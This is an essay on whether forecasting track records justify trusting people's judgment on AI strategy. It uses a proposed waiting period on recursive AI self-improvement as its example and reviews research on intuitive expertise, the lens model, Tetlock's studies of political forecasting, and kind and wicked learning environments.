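# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments and Judgment on AI Strategy

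## The question and the terms needed to ask it

AI strategy means choosing large actions (laws, grants, research programmes, company policies) to try to make the arrival of advanced AI go better. Strategists seldom learn soon whether they chose well, so anyone deciding whether to follow them needs another sign of good judgment. One candidate is a record of accurate forecasts on questions with clear answers. Psychologists and philosophers have studied for decades what such records prove, and a proposal from late November 2026 is a concrete case to which their work applies.

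### A wait of 60 to 90 days

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline for a law on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. He also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces the clause, under which a company that had a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

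Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference between 14 days and 60 to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

Many people would have to judge this proposal. Members of Congress would decide whether to impose a wait and how long to make it. State legislators would also have a say, because Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states may exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses the passage on this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Officials at the agency would have to decide when 90 days was too short. Executives at rival companies must already decide whether to match Anthropic's 14 days, and charitable funders must already decide whether to back groups that campaign for the wait or for something much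 stricter.

None of them can look up how an earlier wait of this kind turned out, because nobody has yet seen a leading AI company keep its best model out of AI research for 60 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei dates the present acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to help build its successors. He thinks slowing down made little sense when campaigners first called for it in 2023, since the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. For embedded evaluators, he can point to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The wait has no comparable set of cases, partly because AI's role in building its successors, which the wait is supposed to restrain, has only just begun to matter.

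Without experience to draw on, people have to rely on models and opinions. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the proposal using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay stays small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates, with wide uncertainty around both.

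These estimates agree fairly well, but they rest on the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People draw very different advice from them. Amodei regards an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China, since he thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He reckons that the proposal would slow it to about 85, when the driver ought to stop. A legislator could accept every number in the simulations and still not know which of the three to listen to, because they disagree about how much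 time safety research needs and about what China would do.

Funders, governments and ordinary readers have to choose whose advice on AI strategy to follow before anyone knows the outcome. If they choose by a sign that has little to do with good strategy, they will give money and authority to the wrong people and may not notice for years.

### Judgment, and questions that can be scored

The legislator wants an adviser with good AI strategy judgment, meaning the ability to judge which large actions will make the arrival of advanced AI go better. This differs from knowing a great deal about AI and, at least on its face, from predicting what AI will be able to do next year.

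Such judgment is intuitive when it comes to mind without steps that the person could set out, as when a former regulator reads the clause on the wait and immediately senses that companies will get round it by releasing many small upgrades. It is deliberate when the person works it out in steps that others can inspect, as Gould and Bostock did with their simulation. Real advice nearly always mixes the two. In his estimate, Lifland assumes that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement of a model. He calls this assumption generous, but judging how generous it is still takes intuition. Such intuition can be superb or worthless. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein have set out conditions for trusting it, and a related line of research separates "kind" settings, where past experience matches the present task, from "wicked" ones, where it differs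 in ways that lead people to learn false lessons.

Forecasters have a way to test judgment that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition. They start with a resolvable question, which is a question about the future whose answer will be settled by a stated date and rule. Metaculus, a website where people post and score forecasts, tells question writers to specify units exactly, give a time zone with every date, and check whether a genuine clairvoyant could answer the question, a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *‘Operationalizable’ questions* gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that causes problems here. Even a clairvoyant who could see the whole next century would need to know what counts as decline.

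Only some questions about the wait are resolvable. "Will Anthropic announce before 1 February 2027 that it has begun pre-training its next model?" is resolvable because it has a date and a rule. The answer is still uncertain, since the company has postponed the start from November to January and, as The Straits Times reported, will delay further if its security work is not far enough along. "Will a 60-day wait make the arrival of advanced AI go better?" has neither a date nor a rule, and it is not obvious how anyone would supply them.

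A track record, in the forecasters' sense, is a person's scored history of answers to resolvable questions. The usual score goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to play the system by announcing something other than what they believed. The Brier score, in the form now common for yes-or-no questions, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. One then averages over all the questions, and lower is better. Take a forecaster who puts 80% on an event:

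- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double these figures.)

The score rewards honesty because its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true chance of the event. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, stating 100% gives 0.20, and stating 50% gives 0.25.

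Brier illustrated his score with ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.42. He also recorded an old complaint against all such schemes, that the best-scoring forecasts may not be the most useful.

### The argument from record to strategist

People already treat predictive success as a credential in AI strategy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented a scenario of the coming years from the AI Futures Project, for which the blog's author had volunteered. It first introduced Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay on the next five years of AI had held up so well that, according to the blog, OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year later. It described Lifland, who now finds 60 to 90 days too short, as a superforecaster ranked first on a forecasting initiative at the research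 organisation RAND. A superforecaster is someone selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. The post also counted a colleague's early investment in Anthropic as a practical form of successful forecasting.

The same reasoning can be used against a person. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, urged readers not to give special weight to the views on AI risk of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most responsible for the idea that AI could end humanity. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2001, he believed that his own small team would probably build a superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel admitted that he picked the bad examples on purpose and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky’s record look better.

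Only Lifland's ranking comes close to being a track record as defined above. Kokotajlo's essay was a narrative, which admirers later read against events, and they forgave some misses: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had written, and the expected rise in AI-made propaganda failed to appear. When Amodei writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy", he means his company's conduct over six years, and nobody has scored that. It makes sense, then, to examine the inference where it ought to be strongest, with a person who has answered many resolvable questions and has an excellent Brier score. Spelled out, it goes like this:

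1. A good track record shows skill and not luck.
2. That skill carries over to AI strategy.
3. Predictive skill is what strategic choice needs.
4. Therefore a good track record certifies its holder as a strategist.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, when the novice lacks the knowledge to check either. He suggests that past track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only an expert could make today may be one that anyone can check later. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only have guessed that it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to see it. If someone is repeatedly right about such things, the novice can conclude that they must know something, without learning any astronomy.

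Goldman's account is more guarded than the argument above, and his qualifications bear on its premises. He worries about lucky guesses, and he answers that many expert questions have an enormous number of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. Most forecasting questions have only two, so premise 1 has to rest on something else, presumably the number of questions answered. He says that a record verifies expertise within the domain where the person earned it, but premise 2 applies the record outside that domain. Several of his best cases are also records of action, such as a mechanic repairing a car so that it runs again. A forecaster's record consists mostly of events that the forecaster did nothing to bring about, so the argument also needs premise 3.

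In a simulation in Huang's *Track Records*, scientists toss a coin of unknown bias, estimate the bias from the results, and have full access to everyone's running prediction score. When they also blend in the opinions of the top scorers, the community ends up less accurate, and worse at recognising who is accurate, than when they rely only on their own tosses, because it settles too early on the views of a few. Huang says later writers have treated track records as the gold standard for judging expertise and assumed that the only difficulty is obtaining and checking them, but the simulated scientists don't face that difficulty. The result is about a community whose members copy one another, so it may not apply to a lone outsider reading a single record. It does bear on a field like AI strategy if the advisers themselves follow whoever has scored best.

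Each of the three premises can be partly true, and the shortfalls compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a good record correlates at 0.7 with real forecasting skill, that this skill correlates at 0.7 with skill at predicting the things that matter in AI strategy, and that this second skill correlates at 0.7 with choosing well. If these links are linear and nothing else connects the record to the choice, the correlation between a good record and choosing well is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. So someone could find each premise fairly convincing and still have little reason to accept the conclusion.

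A record certifies someone's strategic judgment if it justifies, on its own, enough extra trust in that judgment to change whose advice one follows. A record can be evidence of good judgment and still fall well short of this. Suppose a senator has two advisers on AI strategy and, given everything she knows about them, thinks there is a 70% chance that the first is the better strategist. She then learns that the second has a brilliant forecasting record, which she judges to be 1.5 times as likely if the second is the better strategist as it would be if the first were. The odds that the second is better rise from 3:7 to 4.5:7, or from a probability of 30% to about 39%. She is right to count the record as evidence, but she should still follow the first adviser. To reverse her choice, the record would have to be more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as likely if the second adviser were the better strategist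 as it would be if the first were.

How much evidence a policy maker needs to prefer one adviser therefore depends on the case. If two advisers were otherwise equal, any evidence would be enough to choose between them, though such ties must be rare among people with known arguments, careers and conflicts of interest. A policy maker also doesn't always have to pick one adviser. *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction* (Herrmann, 2022) describes rules for averaging many experts' forecasts, in which each expert's weight shrinks exponentially as that expert's errors accumulate. Over a long enough run, the average does nearly as well as the best expert, whatever the sequence of events. This guarantee requires a series of predictions whose outcomes the policy maker can see.

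## When intuitive judgment can be trusted

A policy maker who cannot check a long record of an adviser's predictions can still ask what experience the adviser's intuition comes from, and whether such experience tends to produce sound intuitions. Psychologists disagreed for decades about whether it does, largely because they had studied different professions. Kahneman and Klein, prominent members of opposing camps, spent several years trying to pin down where they disagreed. In 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* reported that they agreed on most points and set out two conditions under which a professional's intuition deserves trust.

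### Fire commanders, nurses and clinicians

Klein belongs to a school called naturalistic decision making, whose members study experienced people at work. In the 1980s he and his colleagues wanted to know how the commanders of fire crews decide well when they have no time to compare options. They guessed that a commander would weigh just two options against each other. In fact the commanders usually thought of only one, and one was enough. Klein's explanation, the recognition-primed decision model, goes like this:

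1. The commander recognises the fire as one of a familiar kind, drawing on patterns from more than a decade of real and imagined fires, and a plausible course of action comes to mind.
2. The commander imagines carrying it out in this particular building and looks for what would go wrong.
3. If nothing would, the commander gives the order.
4. If the plan has a flaw, the commander changes it. If no easy change will do, the commander turns to the next most plausible action and imagines that one instead.

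The commander comes up with a plan by intuition, then tests it deliberately. The search stops at the first plan that is good enough, even if it isn't the best one.

Kahneman and Klein both accept an account of that intuitive step from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters. A cue, meaning an observable feature of the situation, gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", he wrote. On this view, a nurse senses that a baby is ill in the same way that anyone can hear on the phone that a friend is tired. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the experiment that best supports him. Chess masters who glanced at a board could recall it better than weaker players when the pieces stood as they might in a real game, but not when they were placed at random.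 The masters rely on a store of familiar positions, which Simon and a colleague estimated at 50,000 to 100,000.

Neonatal nurses provide stronger evidence of skill for Klein's school than the fire studies do, because blood tests could confirm the nurses' judgments, whereas the school mostly identifies experts by what their colleagues think of them. Some nurses in intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and compiled a list of signs, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the reverse of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training course.

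Kahneman's school, known as heuristics and biases, grew out of failures of expert judgment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt sure, and later named this feeling the illusion of validity. A 1954 book by Paul Meehl had helped him make sense of it. Meehl had reviewed about 20 studies comparing how well professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

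The largest later comparison, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), was less one-sided. It pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas did better in 63 and clinicians in 8, while the other 65, nearly half, showed no real difference. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, which gives clinicians little reason to overrule them. But Kahneman and Klein warn against reading these results as proof that clinicians are stupid. Most of the tasks were noisy, and the formulas were often wrong too. There was no evidence that clinicians missed a strong, simple sign that the formula used.

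The two schools had also used different standards. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with the best people in the same trade, while Kahneman's compare the professional with the best available formula. An experienced clinician can easily outperform a beginner and still be less accurate than a formula, so both schools could have been right about the same person.

### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition develops only if both of these are true:

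- *The environment has valid cues.* There are stable relationships between cues that one could in principle identify and what happens next, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions.
- *The person has had an adequate chance to learn them.* This takes prolonged practice, with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

Given both conditions, they expect people with enough talent to become experts eventually. An expert doesn't need to be able to name the cues, just as a child can recognize a dog without being able to say what makes it one. Validity is a property of the environment and doesn't depend on who is judging. A burning house that is about to collapse very probably shows some early sign, whether or not anyone there can recognize it. Public information gives no such sign that a stock is about to rise, because traders would already have bid the price up. Traders therefore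 learn nothing useful from years of practice at picking stocks.

An environment can be valid and still very uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but some bets are reliably better than others and players can learn with practice to tell which, so Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity environment. They put warfare in the same class, presumably thinking of tactics more than of the course of whole wars. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't excuse a strategist's poor intuition, and one bad outcome doesn't show that a strategist lacks skill.

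An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right. Recognition and guesswork feel alike, and people grow confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak or redundant. Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. To decide whether to believe an intuition, a listener should therefore ask about the environment and the person's history in it, and give little weight to how confident the person sounds.

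The conditions fit an older survey of professions. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because some had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and others at people who work on static problems, such as physicists. As Kahneman and Klein report his review, it sorted professions like this:

- Expertise: livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
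- Poor performance despite experience: stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

Of all these people, the intelligence analyst probably has the job most like an AI strategist's.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and have little or no skill at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at sensing fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will prosper but not whether its shares are underpriced. Klein observes that engineers and weather forecasters tend to know their limits and decline questions outside them, perhaps because they get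 quick feedback on their mistakes. In other fields, neither the professional nor the client can easily see where the skill stops. An engineer might be good at predicting which AI training runs will fail but have no skill at predicting which AI laws companies will obey, and could sound equally confident about both.

### The lens model

An equation makes it possible to separate what the environment contributes to accuracy from what the judge does. Suppose a psychologist predicts how officer candidates will perform, using their test scores, school grades and interview ratings as cues. A statistician can fit two formulas to those cues, each a weighted sum. One predicts how the candidates perform. The other predicts what the psychologist will say about them. The lens model equation, which takes its name from a theory of Egon Brunswik's, then gives the psychologist's accuracy:

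r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r, *achievement*, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re, *environmental predictability*, is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula for outcomes. It measures how well the cues predict what happens when one weights them in the best way.
- Rs, *consistency*, is the correlation between the judgments and the formula for judgments. It is 1 if the psychologist applies the same weights every time.
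- G, *matching*, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the psychologist relies on the cues that matter.
- C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is above zero if the psychologist picks up something real that the formulas miss, such as a cue that the statistician left out.

The derivation splits the outcomes into the part that their formula captures and a remainder, and splits the judgments the same way. Neither remainder is correlated with the cues, so the total correlation is the sum of a term for the captured parts and a term for the remainders.

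For a skilled judge with G = 0.9, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0, achievement in a very predictable environment (Re = 0.9) is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. If Re is only 0.3, the same judge's achievement is about 0.22, and even a perfect judge could not exceed 0.3.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments; the version published in 2008 counts 249 tasks. Average achievement was 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and predictability at 0.79. People did fairly well, but the tasks were far more predictable than most of what strategists face, and about four-fifths of them came from laboratories.

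The same data help to explain why formulas beat clinicians. People lose more accuracy through inconsistency than they gain from the subtle knowledge a formula leaves out. Replacing a judge with a formula for that judge's own opinions raises consistency to 1, so achievement becomes G × Re. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, this was 0.64 on average, against 0.55 for the people themselves. An earlier study of 29 clinicians, who were separating psychotic from neurotic patients, also found that the model of each clinician was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

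Two of their findings are harder to reconcile with Kahneman and Klein, who say that true skill cannot develop in unpredictable environments. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people matched the cues about equally well whether the task was noisy or predictable. Many of these were laboratory tasks with two or three cues, which may be simple enough to learn despite the noise. In the field studies, people did apply their judgment more consistently where the environment was more predictable. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that learning the outcome of each judgment did not measurably help people improve, while information about how the cues relate to the outcome did. The training averaged only about a hundred trials, far less practice than a fire commander gets in a decade, so this does not refute the condition about practice. But it suggests that in a noisy task, people may learn slowly from results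 even when they see them immediately.

### Whether politics has zero validity

Kahneman and Klein say that long-term forecasts of political events and forecasts of share prices are both made, to a good approximation, in a zero-validity environment, where the task is impossible. Much of AI strategy depends on what governments will do years from now, so if Kahneman and Klein are right, a large part of any strategist's intuition is worthless, no matter how distinguished the strategist is.

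Kahneman and Klein's evidence is Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in a piece with the same title, each participant rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position after the next election. The project ran for almost 20 years and collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to a review of the follow-up book, *Superforecasting*. Kahneman and Klein interpret the results as showing that experts predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers. Because the experts failed so consistently, they infer that the fault lay in the environment. They add that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can know.

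Poor expert judgment is weak evidence that the world is unpredictable. In the lens model, an achievement of 0.22 can come from a skilled judge in a less predictable environment (Re = 0.3), or from a judge who relies on the wrong cues (G = 0.3, Rs = 0.8) where Re is 0.9. We can't tell these cases apart just from the fact that experts and novices do equally badly. Kahneman and Klein's own theory allows for the second explanation. They say that experts on international conflicts get delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term judgments. With such feedback, people would fail to acquire skill even if valid cues were plentiful.

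A better test is whether anyone can tell what will happen from what won't. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules extending the recent past into the future beat Tetlock's experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat them by far. This suggests that some prediction is possible, although a simple rule could win just by avoiding the experts' overconfidence. Tetlock also compared "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, with "foxes", who piece together many small ones. Foxes did better, partly because they were more modest, but also because they were better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Without valid cues, nobody could do this consistently except by luck.

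The time horizons also don't match, since most of Tetlock's questions resolved within one, three or five years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that the 2005 book had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting further ahead is futile. They add that critics of experts exaggerated the book's findings, but they confirm that specialists struggled to forecast better than people from other fields.

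Some forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, which reached up to 25 years ahead, could finally be scored in 2022. Specialists had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.034 when forecasting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, against 0.057 for everyone else. Most of their advantage came from distinguishing the likely countries from the unlikely ones. Specialists scored 0.097 when forecasting which national borders would change, against 0.092 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even on borders, both groups beat a rule that gave every case the overall frequency of change, although that frequency was known only in hindsight.

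This evidence is thin. Only 15 nuclear specialists and 9 border specialists took part, they answered in a hurry, and just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and his colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so the results don't show that experts can generally see 25 years ahead. Still, "zero" is too low a figure for the validity of long-range politics. Validity seems to vary a great deal from one question to the next, and specialist knowledge helps with only some questions.

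Tetlock's choice of questions may have made the experts in his 2005 book look worse than they were. The economist Bryan Caplan objected (Econlib, 2005) that Tetlock had left out questions experts would have considered dumb, and so had excluded the matters on which they had reached a solid consensus. Experts may have their largest advantage over newspaper readers on those matters. The objection gives little reason to trust the judgment of AI strategists, though, because people seek their advice mainly on questions that are still in dispute.

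A political expert's hunch today about the year 2035 is unreliable under either explanation, but which one is right affects whether to look for better forecasters. The search is pointless if the environment has no validity, but if the experts of 2005 merely lacked skill, other people might have it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that his later forecasting project for the US intelligence community suggested as much.

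### Reasoning in explicit steps

Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, but AI strategists mostly write out their arguments. People who reason explicitly may not need personal practice, as long as somebody has tested the theory they use. For example, astronomers can predict Goldman's eclipse of 2130 without having practised on it, because their calculation relies on laws that other people have tested on other events. The need for valid cues is harder to avoid, because even a careful argument can't predict an outcome if nothing that anyone can now observe bears on it.

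A formula is the usual remedy for bad intuition, but Kahneman and Klein set strict requirements for building one. It needs the right list of variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify building it, and some assurance that changing conditions won't soon make it obsolete. No similar cases exist for Amodei's proposed wait, and conditions in AI change by the month, so people fall back on simulations like Gould and Bostock's.

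This kind of explicit work has a large advantage over a hunch, because a critic can find an assumption she doubts, change it, and see whether the conclusion changes. But intuition still influences the choice of assumptions, and writing the reasoning down may make its author more confident without making the conclusion more accurate. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that overconfidence comes mainly from how coherent a story is. A long argument is usually a coherent story. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, though the reasoning has no connection to what people then do.

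In that interview Kahneman and Klein did disagree about decisions such as entering a new market or buying another company. Klein thought that these have too little regularity to count as high-validity, but enough for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman trusted intuition less the more unusual the problem was, and advised holding off on intuition until one has done as much homework as possible. Both wanted people to check their hunches deliberately. Klein's preferred way is to imagine how each option might play out and go wrong, as the fire commander does before giving the order (his "premortem" is a version for groups). But the commander's imagined fire is informative because the commander has seen how fires spread through buildings. A strategist who imagines how AI companies would behave during a 60-day wait has to borrow from banking rules, arms control or some other field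 that may not resemble AI.

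## Kind and wicked environments: whether experience matches the task

The medical writer Lewis Thomas described a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was known for spotting typhoid fever in its first stages. The physician believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues with his fingers and then predicted who would fall ill. His predictions were always right because his fingers carried the infection from one patient's mouth to the next.

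The physician seemed to meet Kahneman and Klein's requirements for expertise. He had plenty of practice, and the results were indisputable and came within weeks. The patients on his ward whose tongues worried him did come down with typhoid, so his predictions would have earned an almost perfect Brier score. Yet he had learned something false, and a beginner would have put his patients at less risk.

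The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition* to introduce what he called wicked learning environments. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, restate his definition. An environment is wicked if the feedback from people's actions or observations is poor, misleading or missing. It is kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes directly to the appropriate judgments or actions. They regard a kind environment as necessary but not sufficient for accurate intuition.

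The definition covers two different problems. The typhoid physician had plenty of feedback, but it misled him. The emergency-room physician gets hardly any feedback in Hogarth's other example, which Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* quotes. Patients with minor injuries go home and follow up with their own doctors, and serious cases move to another ward, so emergency staff rarely learn how a treatment turned out.

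People in either position can become very sure of themselves. Hogarth (2002) writes in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* that we record, without effort or intention, how often things happen, and that in a wicked environment we can come to trust responses that are quite inaccurate. This process doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the events they saw were a fair sample.

### The learning setting and the target setting

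In the 2015 paper, Hogarth and his co-authors replaced the distinction between good and bad feedback with a more exact one. A textbook statistician uses a random sample to make an estimate about the population it came from. People drawing on experience usually have two populations, because they learn in one setting and apply what they have learned in another. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

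The paper distinguishes six cases, using the example of a personnel manager. The manager has seen how past recruits' test scores related to their job performance, and now has to use the test on new applicants.

- **A. Perfect match.** The test predicts performance exactly, and the new applicants are like the old ones.
- **B. Match with random error.** The test predicts performance imperfectly, but the errors are just noise. This environment is still kind.
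- **C. Filtered data.** The firm hired only people who scored above 10, so the manager has never seen how low scorers would have performed.
- **D. Changed population.** The local university has lowered its admission standards, and the best-qualified candidates no longer turn up among the applicants. The manager hasn't noticed.
- **E. Outcomes altered by treatment.** Recruits with high scores get excellent mentors, who improve their performance. The manager attributes the improvement to whatever the test measures.
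- **F. No overlap.** The manager judges applicants by their looks, which have nothing to do with how well they will work.

The typhoid physician is an example of case E, except that his treatment made the outcome worse. His rule predicted well for patients he had touched but would have failed for others. Case E also covers combinations of C and D, and a real adviser's experience may well have several defects at once. For example, a former bank supervisor who advises on AI law has seen only banks that got a licence (case C), and she saw how they behave with a supervisor in the building (case E). AI companies may also differ from banks in ways her work gave her no reason to think about.

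Most people assume that the setting they learned in matches the one they are judging. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, attribute many errors of inference to this unnoticed assumption. The assumption is understandable, because people often need only a rough direction, and a slightly mismatched sample will supply that. Also, even a manager who knows that the low scorers are missing has no standard method for working out what they would have done. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer concede that it is unclear how a perfectly rational person should correct for absent or unrepresentative cases.

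A changing world usually produces a mismatch between experience and the task. But the environment can still be kind if the pattern of change is visible in the learning setting, as it is with the seasons. So a person who has watched AI models improve for ten years may have learned something useful about the trend, even though all the models they watched are now obsolete.

The framework also helps to assign blame for bad judgment. An adviser who learned in a kind environment and still judges badly is at fault, perhaps for weighting the evidence wrongly. But if the environment was wicked, an intelligent and careful person could have made the same mistake, so a policy maker who checks only for intelligence and care will miss such errors.

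### Low validity, wickedness and wicked problems

Weak cues and a systematic mismatch between experience and the task are separate problems, though writers often use "wicked" for any environment where experts do badly. A roulette wheel has no valid cues, but it is a kind environment by the 2015 definition because yesterday's spins and today's come from the same wheel. An attentive gambler will correctly learn that nothing predicts the next number. The typhoid physician's environment was wicked even though his cue predicted perfectly.

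Unpredictable environments are easily confused with wicked ones. Larrick and Feiler write that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable. That is true of feedback about a person's skill, since one win at roulette isn't evidence of the gambler's ability, but feedback about outcomes can be accurate even when the task is unpredictable, as when the croupier reports the winning number. Commoncog treats share-picking as a wicked domain, although Kahneman and Klein's complaint about it was that public information contains no valid cues. Hogarth and colleagues note that people may predict worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones, so poor accuracy doesn't show whether noise or wickedness is to blame.

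In the lens model, low validity means a low Re, which limits the accuracy of any judge who has only those cues. Wickedness lowers G, the match between the judge's weights and the best ones. The personnel manager may have found exactly the right weights for past recruits, but those weights may be wrong for the people now applying. A consistent, hard-working judge can therefore have a low G even in a world that is quite predictable.

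More experience helps with only the first of these defects, random error. In a noisy but kind environment, random errors cancel out as cases accumulate, so a manager who has seen 500 recruits knows much better how far to trust the test than one who has seen 10. But if all 500 had mentors, the manager has a precise estimate only of how high scorers perform with mentors. Hogarth and colleagues warn that larger samples might not help when a mismatch is partly systematic.

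Misattribution has probably added to the confusion. Wellock (2026), in *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection*, credits the distinction between kind and wicked environments to Kahneman and Klein, and describes wicked feedback as "delayed, noisy, incomplete, or misleading". Hogarth introduced the terms eight years before Kahneman and Klein's joint paper. Kahneman and Klein's own two conditions concern whether the cues are valid and whether people have a chance to learn them. Anyone who thinks those conditions are all there is to the kind/wicked distinction will fail to separate noise from a mismatch between experience and task, and may then expect more practice to fix both.

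A third idea, "wicked problems", shares only the adjective with wicked environments. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber gave this name to social policy problems that nobody can formulate definitively. They listed ten properties of such problems. People who disagree about a problem's cause will also disagree about what would count as solving it. Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and there is no immediate test of them. Each problem is essentially unique. Every attempt to solve one is a "one-shot operation" with permanent effects, so planners can't learn by trial and error.

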